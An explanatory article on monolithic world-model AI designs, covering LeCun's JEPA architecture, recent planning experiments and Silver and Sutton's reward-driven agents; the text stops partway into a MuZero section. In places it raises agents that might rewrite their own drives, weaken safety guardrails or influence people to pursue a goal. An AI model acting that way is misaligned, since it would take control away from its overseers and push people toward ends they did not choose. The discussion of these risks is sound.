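# Monolithic world-model designs for AGI: how a single system would learn, plan and act, and how it can fail

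## What a monolithic world-model agent is

A monolithic world-model agent is a proposed form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can handle most tasks people can, including tasks new to it. A single system learns from experience how its surroundings change and how its own actions affect them. Before acting, it predicts where several courses of action would lead and takes the one that scores best on a single measure. A composite design instead gets its generality from separate systems, such as one for recognizing objects and another for planning routes, which engineers build and connect through explicit inputs and outputs.

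The best-known version of the monolithic proposal comes from Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who was chief AI scientist at Meta when he published it in 2022. However, in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) argued that the term AGI makes no sense because human intelligence is itself highly specialized. Other versions come from reinforcement learning and large language models. The versions differ considerably but draw on a common set of components.

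### The parts

An agent receives observations, such as camera images, joint angles or the text of a web page. These are bulky and incomplete (a camera can't show what is behind a closed door), so the agent passes them through an *encoder*, a network that turns observations into a list of numbers called the *latent state*. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes this as zₜ = φ(hₜ), where zₜ is the latent state, φ is the encoder and hₜ is the history of observations and actions up to time t. The latent state is different from the real state of the world, which the agent may never have direct access to. It has to hold whatever matters for acting well. Zhu calls a latent state "control sufficient" when an agent working from zₜ alone could do as well as one working from the full history. Low prediction error does not show that a latent state is control sufficient,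 since an encoder can keep what is easy to predict and drop what the task needs.

The *world model* takes the current latent state zₜ and an action aₜ and predicts the probability of each possible next latent state, p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ). Feeding each prediction back into the model produces a sequence of states called a *rollout*. A *cost* function assigns a number to each state, and the agent tries to keep that number low. Reinforcement learning usually reverses the sign and calls the number *reward*, which the agent tries to raise. Because a rollout must end, a *critic*, or *value function*, estimates the total cost after the last predicted state.

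Either a *planner* or a *policy* can then pick the action. A planner compares the predicted outcomes of several action sequences. A policy maps the state directly to an action, without comparing outcomes at that moment. The distinction is less clear in practice because engineers can train a policy on rollouts from the world model, so that the comparison happens during training and the finished agent only reacts to the current state.

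### One cycle of predicting and acting

A planner scores each candidate plan with a sum:

total cost = predicted cost of each step + critic's estimate from the last predicted state

Suppose a delivery robot has to take a parcel to the far end of a hospital floor. Its encoder turns the camera image into a latent state, and its world model rolls out three plans of two steps each. The main corridor is busy, so its two steps have costs of 2 and 2, and the critic adds 3 for the rest of the trip, for a total of 7. The service passage has costs of 1 and 1, and the critic adds 3, for a total of 5. A detour through another ward has costs of 4 and 3, and the critic adds 2, for a total of 9. The planner picks the service passage because it has the lowest total.

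The robot now carries out only the first action of that plan, the turn into the passage. It looks again and sees a cleaning cart in the way. The encoder produces a new latent state that includes the cart, and the world model predicts again from that state. The predicted cost of continuing through the passage is now 8, up from the earlier forecast of 5, and the predicted cost of turning back to the main corridor is 6, so the robot turns back.

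Engineers call this loop *model-predictive control*. LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a similar process, in which the agent searches for the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost, outputs the first action or first few, and repeats. As Zhu notes, constant replanning makes the agent tolerant of small prediction errors because each new observation corrects the starting point. It helps less with errors that show up too late. A robot that mistakes a flight of stairs for a ramp may fall before a new observation can correct it. Replanning also doesn't fix mistakes in the cost function. If the function assigns no cost to waking patients, the service passage will keep its low cost however many people sleep beside it.

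### How the parts learn

In *self-supervised learning*, the system hides part of its input, such as the next frames of a video, and learns by predicting it, so nobody has to label the data. In *reinforcement learning*, the system tries actions and learns to favor those that bring more reward. Model-based methods use a world model to do this, while model-free methods learn a policy or value function directly from experience.

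The two signals differ enormously in size. LeCun (2022), in slides for a physics and AI colloquium, put pure reinforcement learning at a few bits for some samples and self-supervised learning at millions of bits per sample. Zhu makes a similar comparison for robots, where an action may consist of seven numbers and a camera image of hundreds of thousands of pixels. This difference is the main reason to learn a world model from observation before using trial and error, but it is a weaker reason than the raw figures suggest, because most of those millions of bits describe things that no decision depends on.

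*End-to-end training* adjusts all the parts together. When every part is differentiable (a small change in its input makes a calculable change in its output), the training procedure can trace an error in the final result back through all the parts and work out how each weight contributed. The encoder then learns features that suit the planner, and the planner comes to rely on those features, even though nobody has written down what the numbers passing between the two mean.

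*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters in use. For example, a kitchen robot may have to work in a kitchen unlike any in its training data. An agent's own actions can also cause distribution shift. A policy that learned by copying human demonstrations was trained on situations that humans got into. Once it runs on its own, a slightly wrong move puts it in a situation the humans never encountered, where its next move is likely to be worse.

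### Three senses of "monolithic"

The word "monolithic" conflates three properties. A design can consist of *one agent*, meaning that a single system handles everything from perception to action. It can have *one shared representation*, meaning that all its parts work from the same learned latent state. And it can have *one objective*, a single number by which it ranks everything it might do. A design can have some of these properties without the others. For example, two robots can share an encoder but pursue different rewards, and a product that looks like one assistant can consist of a dozen separately built programs.

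A system can be divided into named modules and still be a single, monolithic agent. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists six separate modules, and LeCun's 2026 lecture calls the long-term aim an "integrated, modular, cognitive architecture". But the modules pass latent states to one another, and gradients of the cost can flow back through the world model, the actor and the perception module. LeCun also suggests using a single world-model engine for every situation, configured anew for each task, so that knowledge carries over. The cost module outputs a single scalar. An engineer could train some of the modules on different errors, but could not replace any of them without disturbing the rest.

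LeCun's scalar objective can add up hunger, pain, curiosity and whatever else its designers build in. It is still a single objective because these terms trade off against each other in one sum.

The table places the main proposals on the three scales. Its second row includes Dreamer and MuZero, which learn to act with the help of a learned model. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes Dreamer as learning its behaviour inside latent rollouts and MuZero as predicting only the quantities that planning needs. The fourth row covers web agents that consult a separate learned simulator before they click. Zhu contrasts this approach with building the prediction into the policy itself.

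| Proposal | One agent | One shared representation | One objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes, a sum of several drives |
| Dreamer, MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes, total reward |
| Large network with an implicit world model | Once it runs in a loop of observations and actions | Yes, one set of weights | Varies by training stage: first predict text, then earn reward |
| Language-model agent with a separate simulator | Only from the outside | No | No, the simulator has its own target |
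| Video generator on its own | No | Yes | Prediction only; nothing ranks actions |

### From Craik to Dyna

The idea is much older than the networks. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Scottish psychologist Craik (1943) proposed that thinking, like a mechanical calculator, translates outside events into symbols, runs a process on them, and translates the result back. One of his examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations so that their total follows the water level. An organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives in its head and react to situations before they arose. Craik also warned that any model is bound to break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates.

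According to LeCun, control engineers were using equations to predict the results of actions by the 1950s. Neural networks that learned to make these predictions came later. In 1990, Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* combined two networks, a controller that acts and a model that predicts what the controller will sense next, including the activity of special "pain" and "pleasure" inputs. The model learned by reducing the squared difference between predicted and actual inputs, and the controller learned by reducing the squared difference between its pain and pleasure inputs and their fixed desired values. The controller computed its gradients through the model because it could not compute them through the real world. The model therefore had to predict ordinary inputs as well as pain, because an action affects later pain through those inputs.

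On a pole-balancing task with no information about speeds, runs averaged about 25 time steps before learning, and some passed 1,000 within a few hundred trials. The best of these results are weaker evidence for the design because they used exact equations in place of the learned model. Schmidhuber acknowledged several weaknesses. The model might be wrong, it might overwrite what it knew when the controller moved into new situations, or the controller might repeat one action forever and never let the model learn about the others. Freezing the model after an initial training phase would not solve the problem, because that version was "bound to fail" once the environment changed significantly.

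*Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (Thrun, Möller and Linden, 1990), presented at the same conference, used one network to propose a plan and then improved the plan by gradient descent through a chain of learned world models, a method close to that of the planner described above. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) reported results with Dyna, an architecture Sutton described again in 1991. A Dyna agent alternates between acting in the world and practising on a learned model of it. It can apply the same learning rule to both, so it learns from a remembered or imagined step much as it does from a real one. In Sutton's navigation task, the agent learned by trial and error, learned the model and planned routes at the same time. The phrase "world model" became common only after David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the approach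 with modern networks in 2018.

### Which world models count

The term "world model" has since come to cover more kinds of system. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) finds it applied to latent predictors, video predictors and even the predictive structure inside large policies. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025) reports that the chip maker Nvidia includes video generation in its definition, whereas the researchers behind Dreamer treat prediction from actions as the core and prefer to predict latent states.

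To plan, an agent needs to predict how the outcome would differ depending on which action it takes. Action-conditioned predictors can do this, but a generator trained on plain footage cannot because, as Zhu points out, it averages over whatever the people in the footage happened to do. For similar reasons, *World Model for Robot Learning* excludes models that merely produce plausible video.

LeCun goes further and says that world models should not be video generators at all. That seems too strong as a definition, because a generator that takes actions as input can support planning. Planning this way takes a lot of computation, however. *LaLa-World* (2026) explains that the planner must generate the visual details of the future anew for each candidate action sequence it evaluates. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses "monolithic" in a different sense. It calls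 video generation a "monolithic" mapping from input to frames, meaning that the world model inside the generator is not a separate component, but a generator built this way is still not an agent.

Language models are hard to classify. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) treats them as the standard example of an *implicit world model*, which is knowledge of how things work that is spread through a network's weights rather than held in a separate component. Their pretraining objective has no explicit notion of action, but text describes actions and their consequences, and a network that predicts text well may learn about both. Zhu thinks this is likely enough to take seriously but adds that plausible continuations do not guarantee reliable predictions for unfamiliar interventions or over long horizons. An implicit world model is part of a monolithic agent when the same network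 also chooses the actions, though experiments are needed to determine how good the model is.

People who agree on all these definitions still disagree about whether to build a monolithic world-model agent, and their disagreement centers on five questions. Does training the parts together produce a more capable system than training them separately and then assembling them? How does the agent behave when its model is wrong, or when the world changes after training? Can a cost or reward function determine what the agent will pursue? What happens if a great many copies of the agent share one set of values? Can anyone inspect the agent and find out what it has learned?

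## LeCun's proposal to plan with a predictive model and a built-in cost

LeCun's architecture is a convenient place to start on these questions because it makes the world model, the planner and the cost separate parts. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* is a position paper and reports no experiments. LeCun claims no priority for its ideas, almost all of which others had already proposed in some form. He adds a way to fit them together and argues that a machine built this way would need far less practice than existing systems.

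### Why learn by watching

LeCun's argument starts with the observation that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. In its summary of the proposal, Meta AI estimated that the best autonomous driving systems of the time needed millions or billions of labeled examples and millions of simulated trials, and still drove less reliably than people. LeCun attributes the difference to the world model the teenager already has before the first lesson. After years of watching things roll, slide and fall, a new driver can foresee that a car will skid if it takes a bend too fast. A system that learns only by reinforcement may need thousands of trials to learn this.

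Infants learn much of this before they can do much to the world. They learn early that hidden objects still exist, and at around nine months that unsupported objects fall. Watching is also cheaper and safer than trial and error with a real car. LeCun therefore wants a machine to learn as much as it can from observation and to save its trials for what observation can't teach. He leaves open how much that is. The teenager's 20 hours of driving practice don't answer this either, because evolution also shaped the human brain, and nobody knows how much of the teenager's quick learning comes from evolution and how much from childhood.

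LeCun's single, reconfigurable world-model engine is also meant to reduce how much practice an agent needs. He expects only a small share of its parameters to vary from task to task, so a robot could use what it learned about balance from stacking boxes when it carries a tray. But with a single engine, the agent can think through only one complex task at a time. LeCun suspects that people also have one such engine, somewhere in the prefrontal cortex, and that this is why they can do only one piece of conscious reasoning at once. The engineering argument doesn't depend on this speculation about the brain.

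The most distinctive part of the proposal concerns what to predict. No machine can work out from a video how the leaves of a tree will be moving a minute later, yet a model that generates future frames has to draw the leaves anyway. Drivers manage without this. They can't foresee every car and traffic light on a half-hour trip, but they can say roughly when they will arrive. LeCun concludes that a world model should predict abstract features and let the unpredictable detail go. (He has a related complaint about language models, which is that much of common sense never appears in text.)

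### Six modules and one cost

| Module | What it does | Where its behavior comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Configurator | Adjusts the other modules for the task at hand | Not specified |
| Perception | Estimates the current state from sensor signals | Learning |
| World model | Fills in what the sensors missed and predicts future states | Learning |
| Cost | Scores how bad a state is for the agent | Partly built in, partly learned |
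| Short-term memory | Stores past, current and predicted states with their costs | Records from each episode |
| Actor | Proposes and improves actions, or reacts at once | Search and learned policies |

The configurator adjusts the other modules for the task at hand. If a robot has to find a cup in a cluttered drawer, the configurator would tune perception to cups, set the world model to predict how small objects move when a hand pushes them, and change the cost so that finding the cup lowers it. With the memory, the agent doesn't have to describe the whole world again at every step. When someone carries a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room, the agent only has to update the entries for the bottle and the two rooms.

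LeCun defines the cost of a state s as the sum of an intrinsic cost (IC) and a trainable cost (TC), which is the critic:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

Each ICᵢ is a drive built in by the designers. A robot might incur a cost when a joint takes too much force or the battery runs low, and LeCun also suggests social terms, such as a low cost when nearby people are happy. He insists that learning must not be able to change these terms, because an agent that could rewrite its own drives might drift toward bad behavior. Each TCⱼ is a learned forecast of future intrinsic costs.

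The configurator sets the weights u and v and can change them from one task to the next. Suppose a planned movement has a force cost of 4 and a battery cost of 1. With both weights at 1, the intrinsic cost is 5. If the configurator halves the weight on force, the intrinsic cost falls to 3, although neither drive has changed. So even if designers could write down the right drives, which many critics doubt, the balance between them could still change. LeCun warns that complicated adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the agent's basic drives hard to control, including any safety guardrails among them, and he would rather leave most of the flexibility to the critic module.

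The critic learns from the memory. At each moment the intrinsic cost module stores the time τ, the state s_τ and the intrinsic cost IC(s_τ). Later the critic retrieves an old state and the cost recorded a time δ after it, and adjusts itself to reduce the squared difference between that cost, IC(s_{τ+δ}), and its own prediction, TC(s_τ). The critic can also learn from accidents the agent only imagined while planning, because the memory stores those states too. A good critic saves computation, because the planner doesn't have to roll the world model out as far.

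### Reacting and planning

The agent can act in two modes, which LeCun compares to the fast and slow thinking described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In Mode-1, which is reactive, the encoder turns the observation into a state s[0], a policy A turns the state into an action a[0] = A(s[0]), and the agent carries out the action without consulting the world model or the cost. The agent may still run the world model one step ahead in the background and compare the prediction with what happens next, so the model can keep improving.

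In Mode-2, the agent plans with the same loop of predicting, scoring and replanning that the hospital robot used. The robot compared three ready-made plans, whereas LeCun's actor proposes one sequence of actions, has the world model and the cost module score it, and then changes the actions to lower the total cost. It repeats this until it has a low-cost sequence, then sends the first action or the first few to the motors. The memory stores the states and their costs.

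Because the model and the cost are differentiable, the agent can calculate how a slightly sharper turn of the wheel now would change the total cost several seconds later, and adjust the wheel accordingly. This is the same calculus that trains a neural network, but it adjusts the actions instead of the weights. The agent can't do this in Mode-1 because the real world provides no gradients. Without a model, it has to try slightly different actions and measure the resulting cost. Gradients help much less when the choice is discrete, such as left or right at a junction, or when a tiny change in the action flips the outcome. For those cases, LeCun suggests older methods such as dynamic programming and tree search.

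Planning is slow and occupies the agent's only world-model engine, so LeCun wants the agent to turn plans into habits. The agent first solves a task in Mode-2, which yields a sequence of optimized actions ǎ[0], …, ǎ[T]. Training then adjusts the policy to reduce D(ǎ[t], A(s[t])), the difference between the planner's action and the policy's action in the same state. After enough of this *distillation*, the policy can handle the task alone, much as a practiced driver changes gear without thinking. The agent can run several such policies at once, and a policy can also give the planner a good first guess to improve on. Distillation also copies the planner's mistakes, including those caused by errors in the world model, such as a wrong prediction of how a car handles on ice.

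### Predicting features instead of pixels

LeCun's candidate for the world model is the *joint embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. Let x be a stretch of video and y the stretch that follows. One encoder turns x into features s_x, another turns y into features s_y, and a predictor estimates s_y from s_x. Training reduces the prediction error

D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

where D is a distance, such as the squared difference, and z stands for whatever matters about y that x doesn't reveal. If x shows a car approaching a fork in the road, z can take one value for left and another for right, and the predictor then gives a different forecast for each. A version for planning also feeds the action to the predictor. Because the error compares features, an encoder that drops the leaves from s_y relieves the predictor of having to forecast them. The architecture has no decoder to turn features back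 into pictures, however, and this makes its forecasts harder for people to check.

Encoders that are free to drop detail can drop too much. The easiest features to predict are ones that never change. If both encoders and the predictor output only zeros for every video, the error is exactly zero but the model has learned nothing, a failure researchers call *collapse*. A version of collapse can also occur when z carries too much information, since the predictor could ignore x and copy the answer from z. LeCun would prevent this by limiting how much information z can carry, for example by letting it take only a few values.

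One way to prevent the encoders from collapsing is to train the system to give a high error to mismatched pairs of x and y. LeCun argues against these *contrastive* methods because the number of mismatched pairs they need may grow exponentially with the number of feature dimensions. He prefers *regularization*, which adds a term to the loss that penalizes uninformative features. His example is VICReg, a 2021 method by Bardes, Ponce and LeCun. Over a batch of inputs, a variance term keeps the spread of each feature above a threshold, and a covariance term pushes the correlations between features toward zero. The variance term penalizes constant features, but it would not penalize an encoder that copied one informative number into every position, so the covariance term is needed to do that.

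In 2025, Balestriero and LeCun proposed LeJEPA, which uses a different regularizer called SIGReg. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, applied it to a world model for planning. SIGReg pushes the features of many inputs toward a Gaussian cloud that spreads equally in every direction. Checking the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so the method projects it onto random lines (1,024 of them in LeWorldModel) and tests whether the points on each line follow a bell curve. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, a cloud that passes on every possible line must have the right shape overall, and a large sample of lines approximates this. Collapsed features form a single point and fail on every line. The full loss is short:

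loss = prediction error + λ × SIGReg

Only λ needs tuning in practice. PLDM, the closest earlier method that also trained the encoder and predictor together, had a seven-term loss with six settings to tune, and Maes and colleagues found its training noisier.

### Tests on robots and in simulation

V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group at Meta released in 2025, is the closest thing to a test of learning by watching. *VJEPA* (2026), a separate paper on probabilistic versions of the architecture, summarizes the approach. The researchers first trained a JEPA on a large amount of internet video, then added a lightweight predictor that takes a robot's actions as input. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, could plan manipulation tasks for robot arms in new laboratories without training on those tasks. This is the order of learning LeCun recommends, with most of the data coming from observation and a smaller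 amount from action. But the features were already fixed after the video stage, so learning to control the robot did not shape them.

LeWorldModel trains both parts together from raw images. It has 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on one graphics processor. Maes and colleagues trained it on recorded sequences of images and actions from four simulated tasks, without rewards. To plan, the model encodes a picture of the goal and predicts the outcomes of many candidate action sequences. The cost of each candidate is the squared distance between the features of its last predicted state and those of the goal picture. The model then samples new candidates near the ones with the lowest cost and repeats the process.

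On Push-T, where the agent has to push a T-shaped block into position, LeWorldModel achieved an 18% higher success rate than PLDM. It also beat DINO-WM, which relies on a large pretrained image encoder, and planned up to 48 times faster, in under a second. DINO-WM did slightly better at moving a cube in three dimensions, and both other models beat LeWorldModel on the easiest task, moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that such a simple environment has too little variety to fill a high-dimensional Gaussian cloud. If so, the method used to prevent collapse can also hurt performance.

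The researchers also tested LeWorldModel with a method from infant research, in which psychologists check whether a baby is surprised by an impossible event. They measured surprise as a jump in the model's prediction error. The error rose significantly when an object teleported, in all three test environments, and much less when an object suddenly changed color. At least in small worlds with a few objects, this fits LeCun's hope that prediction alone would teach a machine some basic physics.

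*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) added a policy to this kind of model and trained the encoder, dynamics and policy in a single stage. The system can act directly from the policy, or it can sample plans from the policy and improve them by gradient descent through the world model. LeCun had suggested this combination of modes. Across ten simulated tasks, the system reached the goal 93.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel. The gap was widest when the robot had to handle objects. On the Transport task, for example, success rose from 2.8% to 83.3%. Most of these goals were 25 steps away. When the researchers moved the goal 100 steps away on four of the tasks, success fell to 46.2%, compared with 10.9% for LeWorldModel.

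Some of LeWAM's advantage probably comes from imitation rather than better prediction, because its policy learned from recorded actions, including expert demonstrations. In LeCun's scheme, the policy instead learns from the planner. Fu and colleagues report that LeWAM was competitive on physical robots with established methods for copying demonstrations, which is encouraging for the policy but provides little evidence about planning.

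LeWorldModel and LeWAM both need recordings that include the action at every step, which most video lacks. They show that a small network can learn a usable world model from another agent's recorded observations and actions. This supports LeCun's larger argument less than learning one from video alone would.

### Planning on several timescales

To plan over longer periods, LeCun proposes stacking JEPAs into a hierarchy, H-JEPA, in which higher levels predict further ahead in less detail. A system can't plan a half-hour trip to work as a series of muscle movements, but its top level might plan to drive to the station and catch a train. The top level's "actions" are conditions for the level below to satisfy, such as being at the station. Each level breaks its conditions down for the next, until the lowest level controls the limbs. The 2022 paper described this structure but, as *VJEPA* points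 out, gave no concrete training objective or learning algorithm for it.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) describes a system that plans at several levels, the lowest of which is LeWorldModel. Each higher level encodes every second state from the level below, so one step at level 3 covers four steps at level 1. Each level has its own predictor and SIGReg term, but all levels train together, and errors at the top adjust the encoders below. The top level plans toward the goal image, its first predicted state becomes the subgoal for the next level down, and level 1 produces the motor commands.

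The gains were largest in AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot navigates a maze using images. The robot reached the goal 18% of the time with one level, 39% with two and 73% with three, and planning took less computation than with the flat model. Adding a fourth level lowered success to 63%. Probes that Zhang and colleagues trained on the features could recover the robot's position at every level, but they recovered its leg pose less well at higher levels. This is the kind of abstraction LeCun predicted, since legs swing back and forth too quickly to forecast far ahead.

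The improvement in this maze depended on both the subgoals and the more abstract features. When the researchers planned with level 1 alone but measured the distance to the goal in level 3's features, the three-level model succeeded only 22% of the time. HWM, a rival hierarchy with the same timescales but one set of features shared across all levels, had a little over half the full system's success rate.

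Results on other tasks were mixed. H-JEPA and HWM navigated four rooms about equally well. On Push-T, the three-level model performed poorly however much computation it had, probably because the recorded episodes were too short. Higher levels need longer clips, so this model could use only 58% of the data available to the flat one. Higher levels also discarded detail only when some parts of the scene changed at least twice as fast as others, which did not happen in the manipulation tasks. This is a limitation for a design meant to be general, because much of what people would want a robot to do involves picking up and placing objects.

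### When prediction discards the wrong things

LeCun assumes that a model can safely ignore most of what it can't predict. Zhang and colleagues found a clear counterexample when they moved to DROID, a collection of real robot videos in which the room, the lighting and the objects change with every recording. Within a recording, the room is perfectly predictable, while the arm moves. The encoder kept information about the room and dropped the arm, which was enough to do well in training, but planning performance was zero.

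SIGReg couldn't prevent this because it checks that the features vary across the whole dataset, and features that only identify the room vary a lot between recordings. In DROID, differences between recordings accounted for 75% of the feature variance, compared with 28% in the simulated cube task, where the background hardly changes.

The researchers fixed the problem by adding a loss that trains the model to infer which action connected two successive states, which an encoder that leaves out the arm can't do. With this loss, the one-level model became a strong baseline, and adding a second level improved it further. But DROID has no simulator, so the researchers scored each plan by how closely its path matched the human operator's. They have not yet tested the hierarchy on a physical robot.

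LeCun foresaw that a JEPA might need help learning useful features, and suggested training it to also predict quantities relevant to the task. The DROID result suggests that a JEPA does need some help of this kind in ordinary surroundings. This weakens the case for learning from passive video, because the fix that worked requires data on the robot's actions.

### What trains what

LeCun doesn't explicitly say whether he would train the whole agent end to end. He says that the cost gradients flowing back through the modules are "for planning, reasoning, and learning", but he describes separate training methods. The world model learns by predicting, the critic learns from remembered costs, and the policy learns from the planner's solutions, while the intrinsic cost doesn't learn. He allows the levels of the hierarchy to be trained either one at a time or all together. The most natural reading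 is that the agent chooses its actions using a single cost, but its parts are trained with several different losses.

Using the cost to train every part of the agent, including the world model, is risky. Training might then lower the predicted cost by making the model's forecasts more optimistic, without improving the agent's actions.

The 2026 papers use "end-to-end" in a narrower sense. Maes and colleagues train an encoder and a predictor together, Zhang and colleagues add the higher levels, and Fu and colleagues add a policy. In all three systems, the planner minimizes the distance to a goal picture. Training does not use this distance. None of the systems has built-in drives or a critic, so the papers test LeCun's ideas about prediction and planning but not his ideas about motivation.

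### The missing configurator

LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of his proposal. It is supposed to break a complex task into subgoals and set up the agent for each in turn, but he leaves open how it could learn to do this. The gap is large because nearly everything that would make the agent general depends on the configurator. Without it, a person has to decide what the world model should attend to and what the cost should reward.

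H-JEPA fills part of the gap by finding its own subgoals, but these are points at fixed intervals along a predicted path toward a picture that a person has supplied. A commuter, by contrast, has to choose the train over the car, wait however long it takes to come, and care about the timetable for only a few minutes. Zhang and colleagues propose subgoals of variable length and goals in words as future work, but neither would determine when the agent should change its own cost function.

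Uncertainty is another weak point. LeCun's planner is supposed to consider several possible futures by trying different values of z, but three possibilities per step become 59,049 futures after ten steps. The planner therefore has to prune, and LeCun doesn't settle how the agent should explore the alternatives. LeWorldModel and H-JEPA avoid this growth by omitting z and making one prediction for each action. A network trained this way on squared error learns to predict the average outcome, so if a car is equally likely to turn left or right, the network predicts that it will drive straight into the divider.

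LeCun expected the full architecture to take many years to build. He now pursues it at AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), which he founded after leaving Meta. All four of his H-JEPA coauthors also work at AMI Labs. As of September 2026, the company was still in a research phase and had announced no product. The H-JEPA paper followed in October and proposes testing next whether the gains carry over to a physical robot that can see the results of its actions and replan.

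## Learning the model, the values and the policy from reward

LeCun wants a machine to learn mostly by watching, with a built-in cost function that marks which outcomes are bad. Richard Sutton and David Silver give reward a much larger role. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning. Silver worked on AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and on its successors AlphaZero and MuZero. They expect that an agent pursuing reward in a rich enough environment will learn everything else it needs, including a world model.

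### Why reward might be enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, proposed that all the abilities people associate with intelligence serve to maximize reward. One of their examples is a squirrel trying to avoid hunger, which has to recognize good nuts, handle them, choose where to hide them, remember the places, and bluff so that other squirrels don't steal them. Another is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness, which would have to tell clean utensils from dirty ones and might learn to encourage children to make less mess.

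The 2021 hypothesis is about the abilities an agent acquires while pursuing a goal, and Silver and colleagues suspect that the choice of goal hardly matters. An agent rewarded with +1 for each round pebble it collects might, to collect a great many, have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, and eventually found a pebble-collecting corporation. The older *reward hypothesis*, which slides from McGill University trace to Sutton in 2004, makes a different claim, that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues dispute this claim in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022).

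The best evidence in "Reward Is Enough" comes from Go. Earlier researchers wrote separate methods for openings, tactics and endgames, and struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned all of these skills in a form that already worked together, from a reward that was zero until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. This also supports monolithic designs, because a single objective determines how much each skill should count. The result fits with Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which favors general methods that can use more computation over methods that rely on built-in human knowledge.

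The argument works only if the environment demands intelligence. Bacteria reproduce very successfully in the same natural world as squirrels, without language or planning, so a rich environment and a simple goal don't guarantee much intelligence. Silver and colleagues could reply that bacteria don't *maximize* their reproduction, and that a true maximizer would need more abilities. But this reduces the hypothesis to the claim that the best possible behavior includes whatever abilities it requires, which is close to true by definition. Herbert Roitblat made a similar complaint in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calling the hypothesis so vague that it was almost meaningless.

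Another premise is that a learning agent can find the behavior that earns high reward. Silver and colleagues conjecture that powerful agents in complex environments will do so, but they offer no guarantee about how much experience this would take. AlphaZero could play as many games against itself as its computers allowed, but a squirrel can't learn where to hide nuts from failures that kill it, and it starts life with a great deal of knowledge from evolution. Silver and colleagues accept that some knowledge has to be innate (a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has learned anything), but they expect learned knowledge to matter more in richer environments.

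Silver and colleagues also argue that prediction alone gives no principle for choosing actions, that imitation can't go far beyond what people already do, and that a fixed dataset contains only problems that someone has largely solved. For example, a large collection of videos of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. This is a good argument for including reward and interaction, but it doesn't show that an agent should learn mostly from reward. Silver and colleagues allow an agent to learn from predicting its observations when this helps it earn reward later.

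### From human data to experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, turned these ideas into a proposal for building agents. They argued that systems trained on human data were approaching a limit in mathematics, coding and science, because the data good enough to improve a strong system would soon run out and human data doesn't contain theorems no one has proved yet. Human ratings don't remove the limit, because when an expert rates a good plan before anyone has tried it and underestimates it, training steers the system away from that plan.

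Silver and Sutton's main example of an alternative to learning from human data alone is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with around 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a system that checks proofs. Silver and Sutton also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose language models learned to reason through reinforcement learning. So they are criticizing learning only from human data, and language models can also learn from experience.

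They want agents to change in four ways:

- An agent should have one long stream of experience, lasting months or years, in which it keeps learning. Most chatbots instead start each conversation with little or nothing carried over from the last one.
- It should act through computers, instruments and robots as well as through dialogue.
- Its rewards should be *grounded*, meaning that they measure what happened after it acted. A tutor's reward might depend on the student's exam results, and a cook's on whether people liked the cake.
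- It should be free to find its own ways of reasoning instead of copying human ones. Silver and Sutton point out that an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physics by means of spirits, and only experiments could have corrected it.

No single grounded signal captures what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that combines many signals into one reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent optimizes this reward, while feedback from the user, such as reported satisfaction, slowly adjusts the network. This works only if users notice problems before they become serious and their feedback reflects what they care about. Silver and Sutton say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that their proposal leaves the alignment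 problem unsolved.

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton expect that people will have fewer chances to intervene when agents run autonomously for long periods, and that agents will be harder to interpret if they abandon human ways of thinking. But they argue that an agent that keeps learning can adapt when hardware fails or when it notices that people are upset. They also think slow real-world trials, such as those for a new drug, may limit how fast AI can improve itself.

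Slow trials limit how fast an agent can learn. AlphaProof could attempt 100 million proofs because a computer could check each one, but a health assistant has to wait weeks to find out whether its advice improved someone's sleep. This delay is a large part of why the proposal needs a world model. With one, the health assistant could predict how recommending a gym would change the user's heart rate and sleep, and compare options without trying them all. In lecture slides, Sutton goes further and defines knowledge as the ability to predict experience.

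### How MuZero plans

AlphaZero looked ahead using the exact rules of the game. MuZero had to learn a substitute for the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it at DeepMind from three neural networks:

- representation: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)
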